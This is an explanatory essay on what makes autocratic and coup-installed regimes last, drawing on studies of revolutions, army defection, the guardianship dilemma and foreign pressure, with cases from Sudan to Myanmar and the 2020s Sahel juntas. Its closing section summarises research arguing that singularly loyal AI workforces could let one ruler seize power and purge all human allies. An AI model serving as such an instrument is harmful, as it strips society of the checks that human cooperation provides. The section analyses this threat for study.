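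*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way 2022), a chapter that draws on the same research, counts 20 revolutionary regimes among 355 autocracies. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71 percent survived at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others. If each group's risk of ending were constant, it would be about 1.1 percent a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.4 percent for the rest. A military regime with a 13 percent annual risk would have about a 1.5 percent chance of lasting 30 years. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for income, growth, oil wealth and regime type.

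Levitsky and Way define a social revolution as a violent overthrow from below that breaks the old state and rapidly transforms society. This definition excludes coups. They argue that revolutionary governments provoke wars at home or abroad by attacking powerful interests. Some fall in these wars, and the survivors come out with a united leadership, a loyal army built largely from their own fighters, and few organized rivals. Coup leaders instead take over an existing army, whose officers have their own careers and loyalties.

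Levitsky and Way doubt that the party itself is the main cause. Mexico's revolutionaries founded their ruling party fifteen years after they took power. Cuba's founded their Communist Party six years after the revolution, and it did little for its first decade. If these regimes were already secure, their parties may have been a result of that security. There are only 20 cases, however, and the definition of a revolutionary government covers only those that tried to transform society, which may leave out revolutionaries too weak to try. The researchers checked 219 autocratic leaders who lasted less than a year and found only two more revolutionary governments, Finland's in 1918 and Hungary's in 1919, which they included in the 20.

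Coming to power through revolution did not always protect a regime from its own army. Bolivia's revolutionaries took power in 1952, nearly disbanded the army and then rebuilt it. In 1964 General Barrientos used it to overthrow them.

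## The view that they fall when soldiers stop obeying

Barrientos and his officers wanted to govern Bolivia themselves, but other rulers have lost power because soldiers with no such ambition stopped obeying orders. A government that faces a hostile crowd or a rebel army depends on its enforcers, the soldiers, police and security agents who use force for it. Enforcers can refuse to shoot, change sides or go home. On this view, uprisings and insurgencies end a regime mainly when enough enforcers stop obeying, and a regime whose enforcers still obey can survive huge protests and years of war.

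Syria supports both claims. Hafez al-Assad took power in a coup in 1970, and his son Bashar succeeded him in 2000. When mass protests broke out in 2011, elite army units fired on the crowds. Many soldiers deserted and a civil war followed, but the core of the army fought on and Assad kept power for another 13 years. Rebels launched an offensive on 27 November 2024, and this time most soldiers barely resisted. Many took off their uniforms and left their posts, and the rebels entered Damascus eleven days later. Assad's foreign backers also gave him much less help than before, so the army's collapse was not the only change.

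### Why rulers arm people who could remove them

A ruler might try to avoid the danger by keeping the army out of politics. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, explains why that is risky too. Police and secret police do most of the everyday repression in dictatorships, but they lack the numbers, equipment and training to put down an uprising of tens of thousands. Only the army can do that, which leads to a chain of choices:

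1. The ruler decides whether to use soldiers against his opponents. If he doesn't, a large uprising may overwhelm his police.
2. If he does, he has to give the army more weapons, money and freedom, and the officers know that he can't manage without them.
3. The officers ask for more than the job requires, such as control of their own budget, and threaten to intervene if he refuses.
4. The ruler gives in or defies them. If both sides keep pushing, they can end up with a coup that neither wanted.

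Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who took power in Tunisia by coup in 1987, avoided this bargain by keeping his army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. In January 2011 protesters overwhelmed his police. He ordered the army to help, but its chief, General Rachid Ammar, refused, and Ben Ali fled.

Cuban governments of the 1930s had the opposite problem, because they could not keep order without the army. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) found that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the population is moderate, because rulers don't need the soldiers when the threat is small and give them whatever they ask for when it is very large.

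Coup-installed rulers seldom make the first of these choices, because the army is already in politics when they take over. Giving the work of repression to a secret police force does not solve the problem either. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models rulers who rely on specialised security agencies and finds that the agents can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

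A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem scholars call the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) dispute the usual conclusion that rulers run the greatest risk of a coup when a serious threat makes them build up the army. In their model, the ruler picks a general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in power after that must fight the regime's enemy, which may be a rebel movement or a foreign army.

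A disloyal general therefore has to win twice. Let x be the strength of his army (its resources multiplied by his competence), where the ruler's own guard has a strength of 1, and let T be the enemy's strength on the same scale. The coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1), and the army beats the enemy with probability x/(x + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He rebels if

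x/(x + 1) × x/(x + T) − c > b × x/(x + T)

Suppose his army has a strength of 5, his present position is worth half as much as ruling, and a coup costs him 0.1.

| Enemy's strength | Chance the army beats the enemy | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.32 | Coup |
| 15 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.11 | Stays loyal |

Against the stronger enemy, the general would probably lose whatever he seized, so a coup is no longer worth attempting. A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always keep the army just weak enough to be loyal, though it may then be too weak to win. In the model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects an enemy of strength 15 and builds an army of 5 will face a coup if the enemy's strength turns out to be 5. A ruler who expects the weaker enemy keeps a smaller army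 and may lose to the stronger enemy.

The general in this model always fights the enemy, but real armies can also stand aside. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this risk matters more than the danger of a coup. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to risk much for the ruler. He concludes that competent armies stay loyal only when the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite.

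### When rulers call out the army

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied what armies do when rulers turn to them. They started with 79 largely nonviolent mass campaigns against autocratic governments between 1946 and 2014, then dropped those that had met little repression, because a ruler calls in the army only after the police have tried and failed. They sorted the remaining 40 cases by the army's first response. The table totals the outcomes they list.

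| Army's first response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale force on protesters | 19 | 12 (63%) | 5 (26%) |
| Declined to use large-scale force | 15 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) |

Rulers whose armies disobeyed nearly always fell, but so did most rulers whose armies opened fire. Some of those whose armies opened fire lost the army's obedience later. Venezuela's military dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez, fled in 1958 after a violent crackdown because soldiers had begun to mutiny. Others lost power to senior figures in their own regime, which survived. After Polish troops shot striking shipyard workers in 1970, the Communist Party leadership replaced its head, Władysław Gomułka, and stayed in power.

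Obedient soldiers thus seem to protect a regime better than they protect its leader. The last column is only a rough guide to regime survival, since Iran's monarchy and Gaddafi's regime both ended without a transition to democracy.

The 40 cases also leave out protests that police could contain and those that people were too afraid to start. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* finds that rulers whose security forces are personally loyal to them face fewer mass uprisings. If so, much of the protection that obedient security forces give a regime doesn't appear in a list of uprisings.

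Counts of how rulers fall probably understate the role of protest too. Croissant and colleagues cite data in which nonviolent protest removed only 7 percent of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012. But when generals remove a ruler because crowds fill the capital, as in Egypt in 2011, these counts may record only a coup.

### Cause or symptom

Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, found that nonviolent campaigns are much more likely to succeed if the security forces defect, which they define to include desertion and quietly failing to carry out orders. They also found that defection is much more likely during nonviolent campaigns than violent ones. But soldiers may defect because they can see that the ruler is about to fall, and Dworschak argues in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that soldiers partly choose the side they expect to win. Defection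 could also look more decisive than it is if the largest campaigns both win over soldiers and bring down governments.

The two explanations can work together. An officer who refuses an order alone risks being court-martialed or shot, so each waits for a sign that others will refuse too. *Mass Protests, Security-Elite Defection, and Revolution* (Apolte 2022) models how mass protest can give security chiefs that sign and lead them all to stand aside at once. The protest then matters because it changes what commanders expect of one another, and a ruler can lose an army that looked loyal a week earlier.

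Better data may help to separate the two. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that covers both unarmed and armed campaigns.

Ashley (2026), in *The Dark Side of Defection*, finds that nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013 were more likely to lead to later coups, civil wars and less democratic governments when security forces defected. Soldiers who help a revolution succeed are also well placed to overthrow the government that follows. This qualifies the more optimistic finding of Croissant and colleagues that most cases in which the army declined to repress led to democracy.

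### Which armies obey

Juntas are more likely than other dictatorships to have an army that will use force against crowds. In Croissant and colleagues' data, the army used large-scale force in nine of twelve cases under military regimes, compared with five of fourteen under party regimes and three of twelve under personalist ones. Officers who govern are defending their own government. Geddes argues that officers value the army's unity above office, which is compatible with these data if a junta will shoot at a crowd but gives up power when shooting might split the army.

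Croissant and colleagues also report three features that might affect whether an army obeys. The comparison figures below come from subtracting their counts from the totals.

| Feature | Army used large-scale force where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| A rival security agency watches or balances the army | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Officers come from the ruler's own ethnic group, sect or region | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
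| The army has a record of serious abuses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

With so few cases, one or two different decisions would change these percentages noticeably. The first row is still consistent with *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016), which found defection more likely where rulers had used many measures to protect themselves from their own forces. Such measures can leave soldiers resentful and commanders unable to supervise them.

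Dworschak thinks whether soldiers defect depends on why the forces were divided. Units that a ruler creates to check one another may defect, while units that each specialise in a particular security task tend to stay loyal. According to *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, Peace Science Digest's summary of his article, this is because the kind of division affects which side soldiers expect to win.

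The other two rows suggest that officers obey when they expect to suffer if the regime falls, either because the country identifies them with the ruler or because a new government might put them on trial. Who protests seems to matter less. Protesters came from a broad cross-section of society in 19 of the 21 cases in which the army defected or staged a coup, and in 15 of the 19 in which it used force.

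### Burkina Faso in 2014

Blaise Compaoré took power in Burkina Faso in an October 1987 coup in which soldiers killed President Thomas Sankara. He had an early warning about his troops in 2011. Mutinies over pay and conditions spread through the army to the presidential guard, the country's best-equipped unit, but he stayed in power.

On 30 October 2014, Burkina Faso's parliament was about to vote on letting President Blaise Compaoré run for another term. Crowds pushed past the security forces, stormed the building and set it on fire. Presidential guards shot at protesters elsewhere in the capital, but the regular army did not mount a general crackdown. That evening the army chief, General Honoré Traoré, announced that he was dissolving the government and parliament. Compaoré tried to stay on as head of a transition, but resigned the next day and fled to Côte d'Ivoire.

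The guard had stayed with him longest, but its deputy commander, Lieutenant Colonel Isaac Zida, pushed Traoré aside and took over with the army's backing. Zida handed the presidency to a civilian within three weeks. In September 2015 the guard arrested the transitional leaders and seized power again. Regular army units marched on the capital, and the coup collapsed after about a week.

### Sudan in 2019

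In Sudan, the refusal to obey started lower in the ranks. Omar al-Bashir seized power in a coup in June 1989 and then built up several armed forces that could watch one another. They included a powerful intelligence service and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias he had used in Darfur. Protests over the price of bread spread across the country in December 2018. His security agents killed dozens of people, but the protests continued.

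On 6 April 2019 the protesters reached the army's headquarters in Khartoum and camped outside. Over the next few days, security agents tried to clear the camp by force. Some soldiers and junior officers opened the gates to shelter the protesters and shot back at the agents. The generals had to choose between attacking the crowd, which might set parts of the army against each other, and removing Bashir. They arrested him on 11 April. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the commander of the Rapid Support Forces, sided with the generals, although his force was supposed to protect Bashir from the army.

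Bashir's fall did not clearly end his regime, since the generals who replaced him had all served under him. The defence minister, Awad Ibn Auf, led them for a day before General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan took over. Burhan shared power with civilians from August 2019 and removed them in a coup in October 2021. In April 2023 he and Dagalo went to war with each other. Sudan is a clear example of the aftermath Ashley describes, and it suggests that rival forces can survive the fall of the ruler who set them against each other.

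### Niger and the pressure from the ranks

In Niger, junior soldiers have turned against a junta that is fighting an insurgency. General Tiani justified his 2023 coup by saying that the elected government was losing to jihadist groups, but attacks have since grown worse, and in 2026 they reached the capital. Salah Ben Hammou, who researches coups at Rice University, argues in allAfrica that the junta concentrates power in a few senior officers as the war drags on, while the junior soldiers who do most of the fighting have little say in how the junta runs it. He argues that their frustration then turns into opposition to the junta.

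He traces this over two years. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit, in the country's eastern desert, mutinied over poor living conditions and missing supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Later that year a junior officer confronted General Moussa Salaou Barmou, a senior member of the junta, over how the war was being run and the resources that troops received.

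On 29 August 2026 the challenge reached the capital. Rebels tried to take the presidential palace and state television, then dug in at the airport's military base, according to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report. State media blamed "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Ben Hammou says the rebels included frontline troops from the south-west, where the army has suffered some of its heaviest losses. The authorities arrested dozens of soldiers, and Russia said its troops had helped put down the attack.

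It is less clear whether the soldiers meant to govern. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) concluded three days later that the attack went far beyond a barracks protest, but that the public evidence did not yet show an organised plan to seize power.

McMahon and Slantchev's model seems to predict the opposite, that a strong enemy should make an army loyal, but it has only one general, and he has a good position to lose. If his position in the earlier example were worth only 0.1, he would rebel even against the stronger enemy. A lieutenant at a badly supplied outpost is closer to that case than a general in Niamey is. In August, the junta's senior officers mostly stayed loyal while younger men rebelled.

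*Grist to the mill of subversion* (Gläßel, González and Scharpf, 2020) is a harder test for Ben Hammou. It compares strikes, demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks in counterinsurgencies worldwide between 1950 and 2005, and finds that only strikes raised the risk of a coup. If heavy fighting were enough to turn soldiers against their rulers, guerrilla attacks should have raised that risk too. But most of those governments had not taken power by promising to win the war, and the number of attacks is a poor measure of whether soldiers are getting food and ammunition.

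Mali has so far avoided a revolt like Niger's, despite even greater pressure. An insurgent offensive reached its capital in 2026 and killed the defence minister, General Sadio Camara. Goïta, the junta's leader, took over the defence ministry and stayed in power.

### Why Myanmar's army held together

Myanmar's army has held together through both mass protest and civil war. It overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government in February 2021. Millions of people protested or went on strike, and soldiers and police killed hundreds of them within the first few months. Many young protesters then joined armed groups called People's Defence Forces and fought alongside ethnic armies in the border regions, some of which had been fighting the state for decades.

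Thousands of soldiers and police deserted, but mostly alone or in small groups, and no major combat unit joined the opposition. This is partly because many soldiers live with their families in army compounds, where their superiors can watch them, and the army runs its own hospitals, schools and businesses. A soldier who deserts may lose his home and his pay and put his relatives in danger.

Officers also have a long record of abuses to answer for, including the attacks of 2017 that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The army had already put down mass protests in 1988 and 2007. Gläßel and colleagues add that soldiers in any army fighting rebels tend to see protesters as the insurgents' helpers and so seldom take their side.

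The army was under the most strain on the battlefield. In late 2023 ethnic armies and their allies launched an offensive that took much of the north and eventually threatened Mandalay, the second-largest city. In January 2024 more than 2,000 soldiers, including several brigadier generals, surrendered in the town of Laukkai. The following month the junta began conscription to replace its losses. The soldiers who surrendered did not turn on the junta, and commanders elsewhere kept obeying.

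eNCA's *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* (2026) reports that the army was advancing again by July 2026. China had brokered truces that took two of the strongest ethnic armies out of the war, and without them the People's Defence Forces were short of weapons, ammunition and expertise. The war had killed more than 100,000 people. Pro-military politicians won elections by a landslide, and in April the new parliament made the junta's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, a civilian president.

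The army has also relied heavily on air power, which a few pilots and ground crew can deliver without facing the people they attack. Outlook India's *Myanmar's Military Intensifies Civilian Attacks Under New Leadership* (2026) cites a monitoring group as saying that groups of two to five jets now bomb single targets repeatedly. When Min Aung Hlaing became president, he gave up command of the army to his ally General Ye Win Oo. He therefore depends on the loyalty of a general with his own troops, as the civilian president he overthrew in 2021 depended on his.

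## The view that foreign governments shorten or prolong their rule

China helped Myanmar's army recover by brokering truces between it and two of its strongest enemies. Foreign governments can also work against a coup leader by withholding aid or recognition, or by invading. At the start of the 1930s, General Manuel Orellana resigned in Guatemala after the United States refused to recognise his government. Coup leaders have long taken this danger seriously. When Colonel Jean-Bédel Bokassa took over the Central African Republic on the first day of 1966, his first communiqué abolished the bourgeoisie but promised to respect all foreign agreements. Some scholars think foreign pressure became decisive when the Cold War ended.

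### The turn to elections after 1990

Greek colonels in 1967 and Malian officers in 1991 both overthrew unpopular governments. The Malian officers gave up power in competitive elections the following year. The Greek colonels stayed until 1974, when their intervention in Cyprus brought Greece close to war with Turkey.

In *Electoral Reversals* (2011), Goemans and Marinov argue that each case was typical of its time. They listed successful coups in 164 countries and recorded how long each country then took to hold a competitive election, one in which opposition parties could run and the leader's own office was at stake. Such an election followed within five years of 25 percent of the 167 coups between 1960 and 1990, and 74 percent of the 43 coups between 1991 and 2004. A later version of the paper put the second figure at two thirds, according to The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012).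 Their list is broader than Powell and Thyne's because it includes rebel takeovers, such as Idriss Déby's in Chad in 1990.

Goemans and Marinov found that the coup leader was out of power after about three quarters of these elections, both before and after 1990. Together, the two figures imply that about a fifth of coups before 1990, and a little over half after, led to an election after which the coup leader was out of power. Fewer regimes than that will have ended this way, since some coup leaders had left power before the vote and some winners were probably their allies.

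### Why a coup leader would hold elections

Goemans and Marinov explain the change with a model of a plotter who makes two decisions. He first decides whether to attempt a coup and then, if it succeeds, whether to hold elections. Ruling is worth 1 to him and failure is worth 0. Let s be his chance of seizing power, k his chance of keeping it without elections, e the value to him of what an elected government would do, and q the value of what the present government does. After a successful coup he stays if k is at least as large as e, and otherwise he calls elections. He attempts the coup in the first place if

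s × (the larger of k and e) > q

Suppose a coup plotter has an even chance of seizing power, and an elected government would be worth 0.5 to him. The table shows what he does before and after foreign pressure cuts his chance of keeping power from 70 to 40 percent.

| Chance of keeping power without elections | Value of attempting a coup | If the present government is worth 0.2 to him | If it is worth 0.3 to him |
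|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.35 | Coup, then stays | Coup, then stays |
| 40% | 0.25 | Coup, then elections | No coup |

Foreign pressure raises the share of coups that end in elections partly by getting coup leaders to hold them and partly by deterring coups by people who would have stayed in power. The rise in that share from 25 to 74 percent includes both effects, so it overstates how much pressure shortens the rule of a general who has already taken power.

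The model also implies that a plotter's intentions depend on the type of government being overthrown. Soon after a fair election, a government's policies are probably close to what voters want, so a plotter gains nothing from a coup followed by another election. Anyone who overthrows such a government probably means to stay in power.

Outside governments can rarely react within the few hours that a coup takes, but they can put pressure on the new ruler while he is short of money and unsure of his officers. They have to be quick. According to Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, fewer than half of coup leaders keep power for two years, and fewer than a quarter last six. (Sudduth and Bell's higher figure leaves out placeholders.)

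### How much aid explains

The Soviet collapse led Western governments to promote elections abroad, and it had little to do with events in the countries that later had coups. The end of the Cold War is therefore a useful test of whether Western pressure causes elections. If it does, countries that depend on Western aid should hold elections sooner after a coup than countries that depend on it less, but only from 1991 onwards.

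Goemans and Marinov found that before 1991, a country's dependence on aid made no difference to its chance of holding a competitive election after a coup. Between 1991 and 2001, a country that depended heavily on aid had about a 30 percent chance of holding one in any given year after a coup, compared with 12 percent for a country that depended on it very little. Western donors also began cutting aid after coups in this period, by an average of 20 percent, while earlier coups had left it unchanged.

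A 30 percent yearly chance of an election adds up to 83 percent over five years, and a 12 percent yearly chance adds up to 47 percent. Even the countries with little aid would have held elections nearly twice as often as the average country did before 1991, so something besides aid must have changed. The gap between the two groups is also too wide, because Goemans and Marinov compare countries two standard deviations above and below the average. Aid averaged about 9 percent of GDP across their whole sample, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the lower country's aid would be negative.

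Aid is only one kind of Western influence. After 1991, the odds of holding an election in a given year were about two and a half times as high in former French colonies as in other countries. Goemans and Marinov suggest that France attached strict conditions to its economic aid, and that coup leaders may have feared the French troops stationed in some of these countries.

Niger in 1999 is an example of how aid can shorten a coup regime's rule. Major Daouda Malam Wanké led the presidential guard that overthrew and killed Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, who had taken power in a coup three years earlier. Foreign aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget. Wanké assured the European Union that elections would be held soon, asked for aid, and handed over power to an elected president before the end of the year.

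### Coups against dictators

Countries that were democracies before a coup tend to return to elections quickly, which explains some of the optimism about coups. Coups against dictators have a worse record. Between 1990 and 2015, half of the successful ones produced a new dictatorship, slightly down from 56 percent during the Cold War. The share that led to democracy within two years rose from 14 to 40 percent, mainly because fewer coups replaced only the leader.

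Dahl and Gleditsch argue that a coup's outcome depends on whether people are already protesting. They found that a coup nearly doubles the effect of mass protest on the chance of democratic change, while a successful coup without protest tends to make a country more autocratic. A new ruler who faces both protesters and rival officers has reason to promise the protesters reform in return for protection against the officers. Without protests, he can focus on buying off or purging the officers.

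The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* gives a similar account of Africa, the continent with the most coups. It compares four possible influences on whether juntas gave up power: the unity of the army, the strength of civil society and political parties, pressure from donors, and dependence on trade. It concludes that the army's unity mattered most, followed by civil society. If that is right, donors mainly strengthen one side in a dispute that has already begun.

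### Does condemnation work?

In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) compared records of domestic and foreign reactions to coups with data on how long the new leaders lasted. They found that hostile reactions from abroad shortened a leader's time in office, especially when they came from powerful actors. They also found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organisations mattered most afterwards.

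This result has two possible weaknesses. It measures how long leaders last, so a general who hands over to an elected president counts as short-lived, just like one whose colleagues overthrow him. Foreign governments may also reserve their strongest condemnation for leaders they expect to fall, because offending them has few consequences.

*Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* (Thyne and Hitch, 2020) found that condemning a coup can backfire. When democratic governments support a coup leader, he has a reason to hold elections, since elections help him keep that support. When those governments condemn him, he has less to lose abroad and tends to become more authoritarian to stay in power.

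The two findings are compatible. A condemned ruler may become harsher because he is in more danger and still fall sooner than he otherwise would have. But the link between condemnation and authoritarian rule could also arise because foreign governments condemn coup leaders who have already shown that they don't intend to hold elections.

Rulers condemned abroad can look for other ways to win approval. In *Staying Compliant or Staying in Office?*, Flinchum (2022) found that coup-installed governments sent more troops to peacekeeping missions than other governments, and that those that had received hostile signals from abroad sent the most. These missions earn goodwill and money and keep soldiers busy far from the capital.

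### Foreign sponsors

Thyne and Hitch find Egypt in 2013 the most puzzling case. The army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first democratically elected president, and most Western governments condemned the takeover. American law requires the president to restrict aid after a coup, but Barack Obama avoided calling the takeover one. The United States held back some weapons later that year and released them in 2015. Senators who wanted to cut off aid thought the shock might restore democracy, while their opponents argued that a country loses influence when it pulls away.

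The American decision may have mattered less than either side believed. Within about a week of the coup, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait pledged 12 billion dollars to the new government, roughly nine times America's annual military aid. The political scientist Oisín Tansey argues that foreign sponsors can protect a ruler who took power by coup from Western pressure, so a ruler who holds elections may be doing so only to satisfy his critics. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, Tansey concluded that coups rarely lead to high-quality democracy even when elections follow.

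However, sponsorship does not always make a ruler safer. In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), Adam Casey examined every autocracy that depended on a great power between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, Britain or France had no association with how long these regimes survived, but Soviet support reduced their risk of collapse.

Casey attributes the difference to coups. The Soviet Union made its clients adopt its methods of controlling an army, such as placing party officials and secret police in military units. Western governments mostly trained and equipped armies without tying them to the ruler, which left rulers vulnerable to their own officers. In a later book, described in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), he goes further and argues that Western military aid created the conditions for coups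 during the Cold War.

Ethiopia fits the Soviet half of his argument. The officers who overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974 became Soviet clients. Their leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, defeated a coup attempt by many of his senior generals in 1989, but rebels drove him out two years later, after Soviet aid had ended. The Soviet methods had protected him from his officers, but he still needed Soviet weapons to fight the rebels.

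### Coups since 2020

Officers took power in ten countries between August 2020 and November 2025. By the end of November 2026, none of the coup leaders had handed power to an elected successor. Five years had passed since the coups in Mali, Myanmar, Chad, Guinea and Sudan. Three of these countries (Myanmar, Chad and Guinea) had held elections within five years, the limit Goemans and Marinov used, which is close to the rate Goemans and Marinov found for the 1990s. But in all three, the coup leader became president.

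The African Union's charter on democracy bars anyone who seized power unconstitutionally from standing in the election that restores civilian rule, but the rulers of Chad, Guinea and Gabon all stood and stayed in power. In the earlier data, coup leaders were out of power after 76 percent of post-1990 elections. If that rate still applied, the chance of all three staying in power would be about one in seventy. Three cases are only suggestive, but coup leaders seem to have learned to hold elections without giving up power.

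The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) put more pressure on Mali. When the junta proposed delaying the February 2022 elections by several years, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali, froze the government's assets at the regional central bank and stopped most trade. Mali missed debt payments, but large crowds rallied in support of the junta. ECOWAS lifted the sanctions that July after the junta promised to hand over power by March 2024, which it did not do.

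After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions and also gave the junta a week to restore the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, or face possible military action. Nigeria cut off the electricity it supplied to Niger, and the junta reduced that year's budget by about 40 percent. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an invasion as a declaration of war against themselves. ECOWAS did not invade, and it lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024, while the junta was still holding Bazoum prisoner.

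By then the three Sahel governments had signed a defence pact and announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, which they formally did in January 2025. Their departure removed much of the bloc's leverage over them. The juntas also found other partners. Fighters from Russia's Wagner Group arrived in Mali in late 2021, French troops left in 2022, and Russian instructors later went to Burkina Faso and Niger. A Chinese state oil company lent Niger's junta $400 million in 2024 against future oil sales.

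Russia and China gave the juntas much less support than the Gulf states gave Egypt, so their support probably doesn't explain why the juntas survived. A simpler explanation, based on the model, is that Niger's junta behaved differently from its predecessors because it had less to gain from an election. Officers who overthrew unpopular rulers in Niger in 1999 and 2010 could hand over to an elected president and still get much of what they wanted. Tiani overthrew a president whom voters had chosen two years before, so an election offered him little. The leaders of Mali's 2020 coup and Burkina Faso's first 2022 coup were in the same position, because the presidents they overthrew had won elections within the previous two years or so.

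Foreign pressure was also uneven. After Mahamat Déby took over in Chad, a close French ally, President Emmanuel Macron of France attended the funeral of Déby's father and promised to defend Chad's stability, and the African Union did not suspend the country. A plotter who watched Chad and Niger would have had trouble predicting how foreign governments would treat him. Thyne and Hitch think that consistent rules would give juntas a clearer idea of what they could gain by holding elections.

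Guinea-Bissau is the latest test of this view. General Horta N'Tam promised a one-year transition when he took over in November 2025. ECOWAS suspended the country, rejected the junta's transition plan and threatened sanctions on anyone who obstructed a return to civilian rule. A referendum nevertheless approved a constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency, according to allAfrica. On 24 November 2026 the authorities partly lifted their ban on political activity, but the main party leaders were still in exile and the junta had postponed the December elections. The junta had also purged allies of the ousted president, Embaló, which left fewer insiders who might have welcomed an early election and through whom outside pressure could work.

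### Pressure through local people and direct force

One way foreign governments can end a coup-installed regime is to make ruling harder through sanctions, aid cuts or refusal of recognition, but this works only if someone inside the country responds. The ruler may decide to leave, his officers may remove him, or businessmen may press him to hold elections. *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (Chacha and Powell, 2016) emphasises pressure from businesses. In countries with close economic ties abroad, local and international firms lose money when military rule drags on, so they discourage it.

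If nobody inside the country responds, sanctions can last for years without removing the ruler. General Raoul Cédras overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. The Organization of American States and then the United Nations imposed increasingly severe embargoes on Haiti, one of the poorest countries in the world, but Cédras stayed in power for three years. He agreed to step down in September 1994, when American paratroopers were already in the air.

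An embargo can also weaken a regime without changing anyone's loyalty, by depriving its army of fuel, ammunition or spare parts. For the regime to fall, rebels or a foreign army must then take advantage. A rich sponsor can make up the shortage, as the Soviet Union did for Ethiopia until its aid ran out.

In the second route, a foreign army removes the ruler directly. French troops overthrew Bokassa in 1979 while he was visiting Libya, and American troops ended Panama's military regime ten years later. Neither operation needed the cooperation of the ruler's own officers, although resistance from them makes such operations harder. Foreign interventions account for only about 5 percent of the forced exits in Svolik's data. Patrons sometimes remove their own clients, as when Soviet forces killed Hafizullah Amin in Afghanistan in 1979 and replaced him with a more obedient communist.

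Foreign troops can also protect a government. Nigerian aircraft and soldiers helped Benin's elected president defeat a coup attempt in December 2025, and Russia said its troops had helped save Niger's junta in August 2026. A ruler with foreign troops depends less on his own soldiers, but the foreign government can withdraw its troops.

The two routes sometimes combine. Yahya Jammeh, who took power in the Gambia in a 1994 coup, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. ECOWAS governments sent troops across the border the following month. Jammeh's army chief said he would not order his men to fight them, and Jammeh flew into exile two days after the troops entered.

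## The case that AI would free rulers from soldiers, officials and allies

A ruler whose guards were machines that could do a soldier's work and obeyed only him would not have to fear a refusal like that of Jammeh's army chief, though he might still lose the battle. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, which spreads power across society whether the ruler likes it or not. If AI could do all of this work and took orders from one person, he could rule without anyone else's cooperation.

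Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mostly about how someone might seize power, but they also argue that a ruler who has done so could later replace everyone who helped him, including his closest allies, with AI systems. Goldring and Matthews think that rulers spare most of their officers from purges because they need them against unrest and foreign enemies. If machines could do that work, a ruler would lose much less by purging his officers.

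*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about dictators whose AI systems run the main functions of the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to democracies. It argues that governments of every kind have served people's interests largely because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service.

Forethought's researchers said in April 2025 that all this would require AI far more capable than any then available. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. They added that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

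### What loyalty means for a machine

A ruler has to win and keep human subordinates' loyalty with pay, promotion or fear. Forethought's researchers use "singular loyalty" to describe an AI workforce that carries out the orders of one person or a small group because its developers built it that way. The argument depends on the machines obeying, which some writers doubt. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), for example, argues that machine loyalty is not loyalty in human terms.

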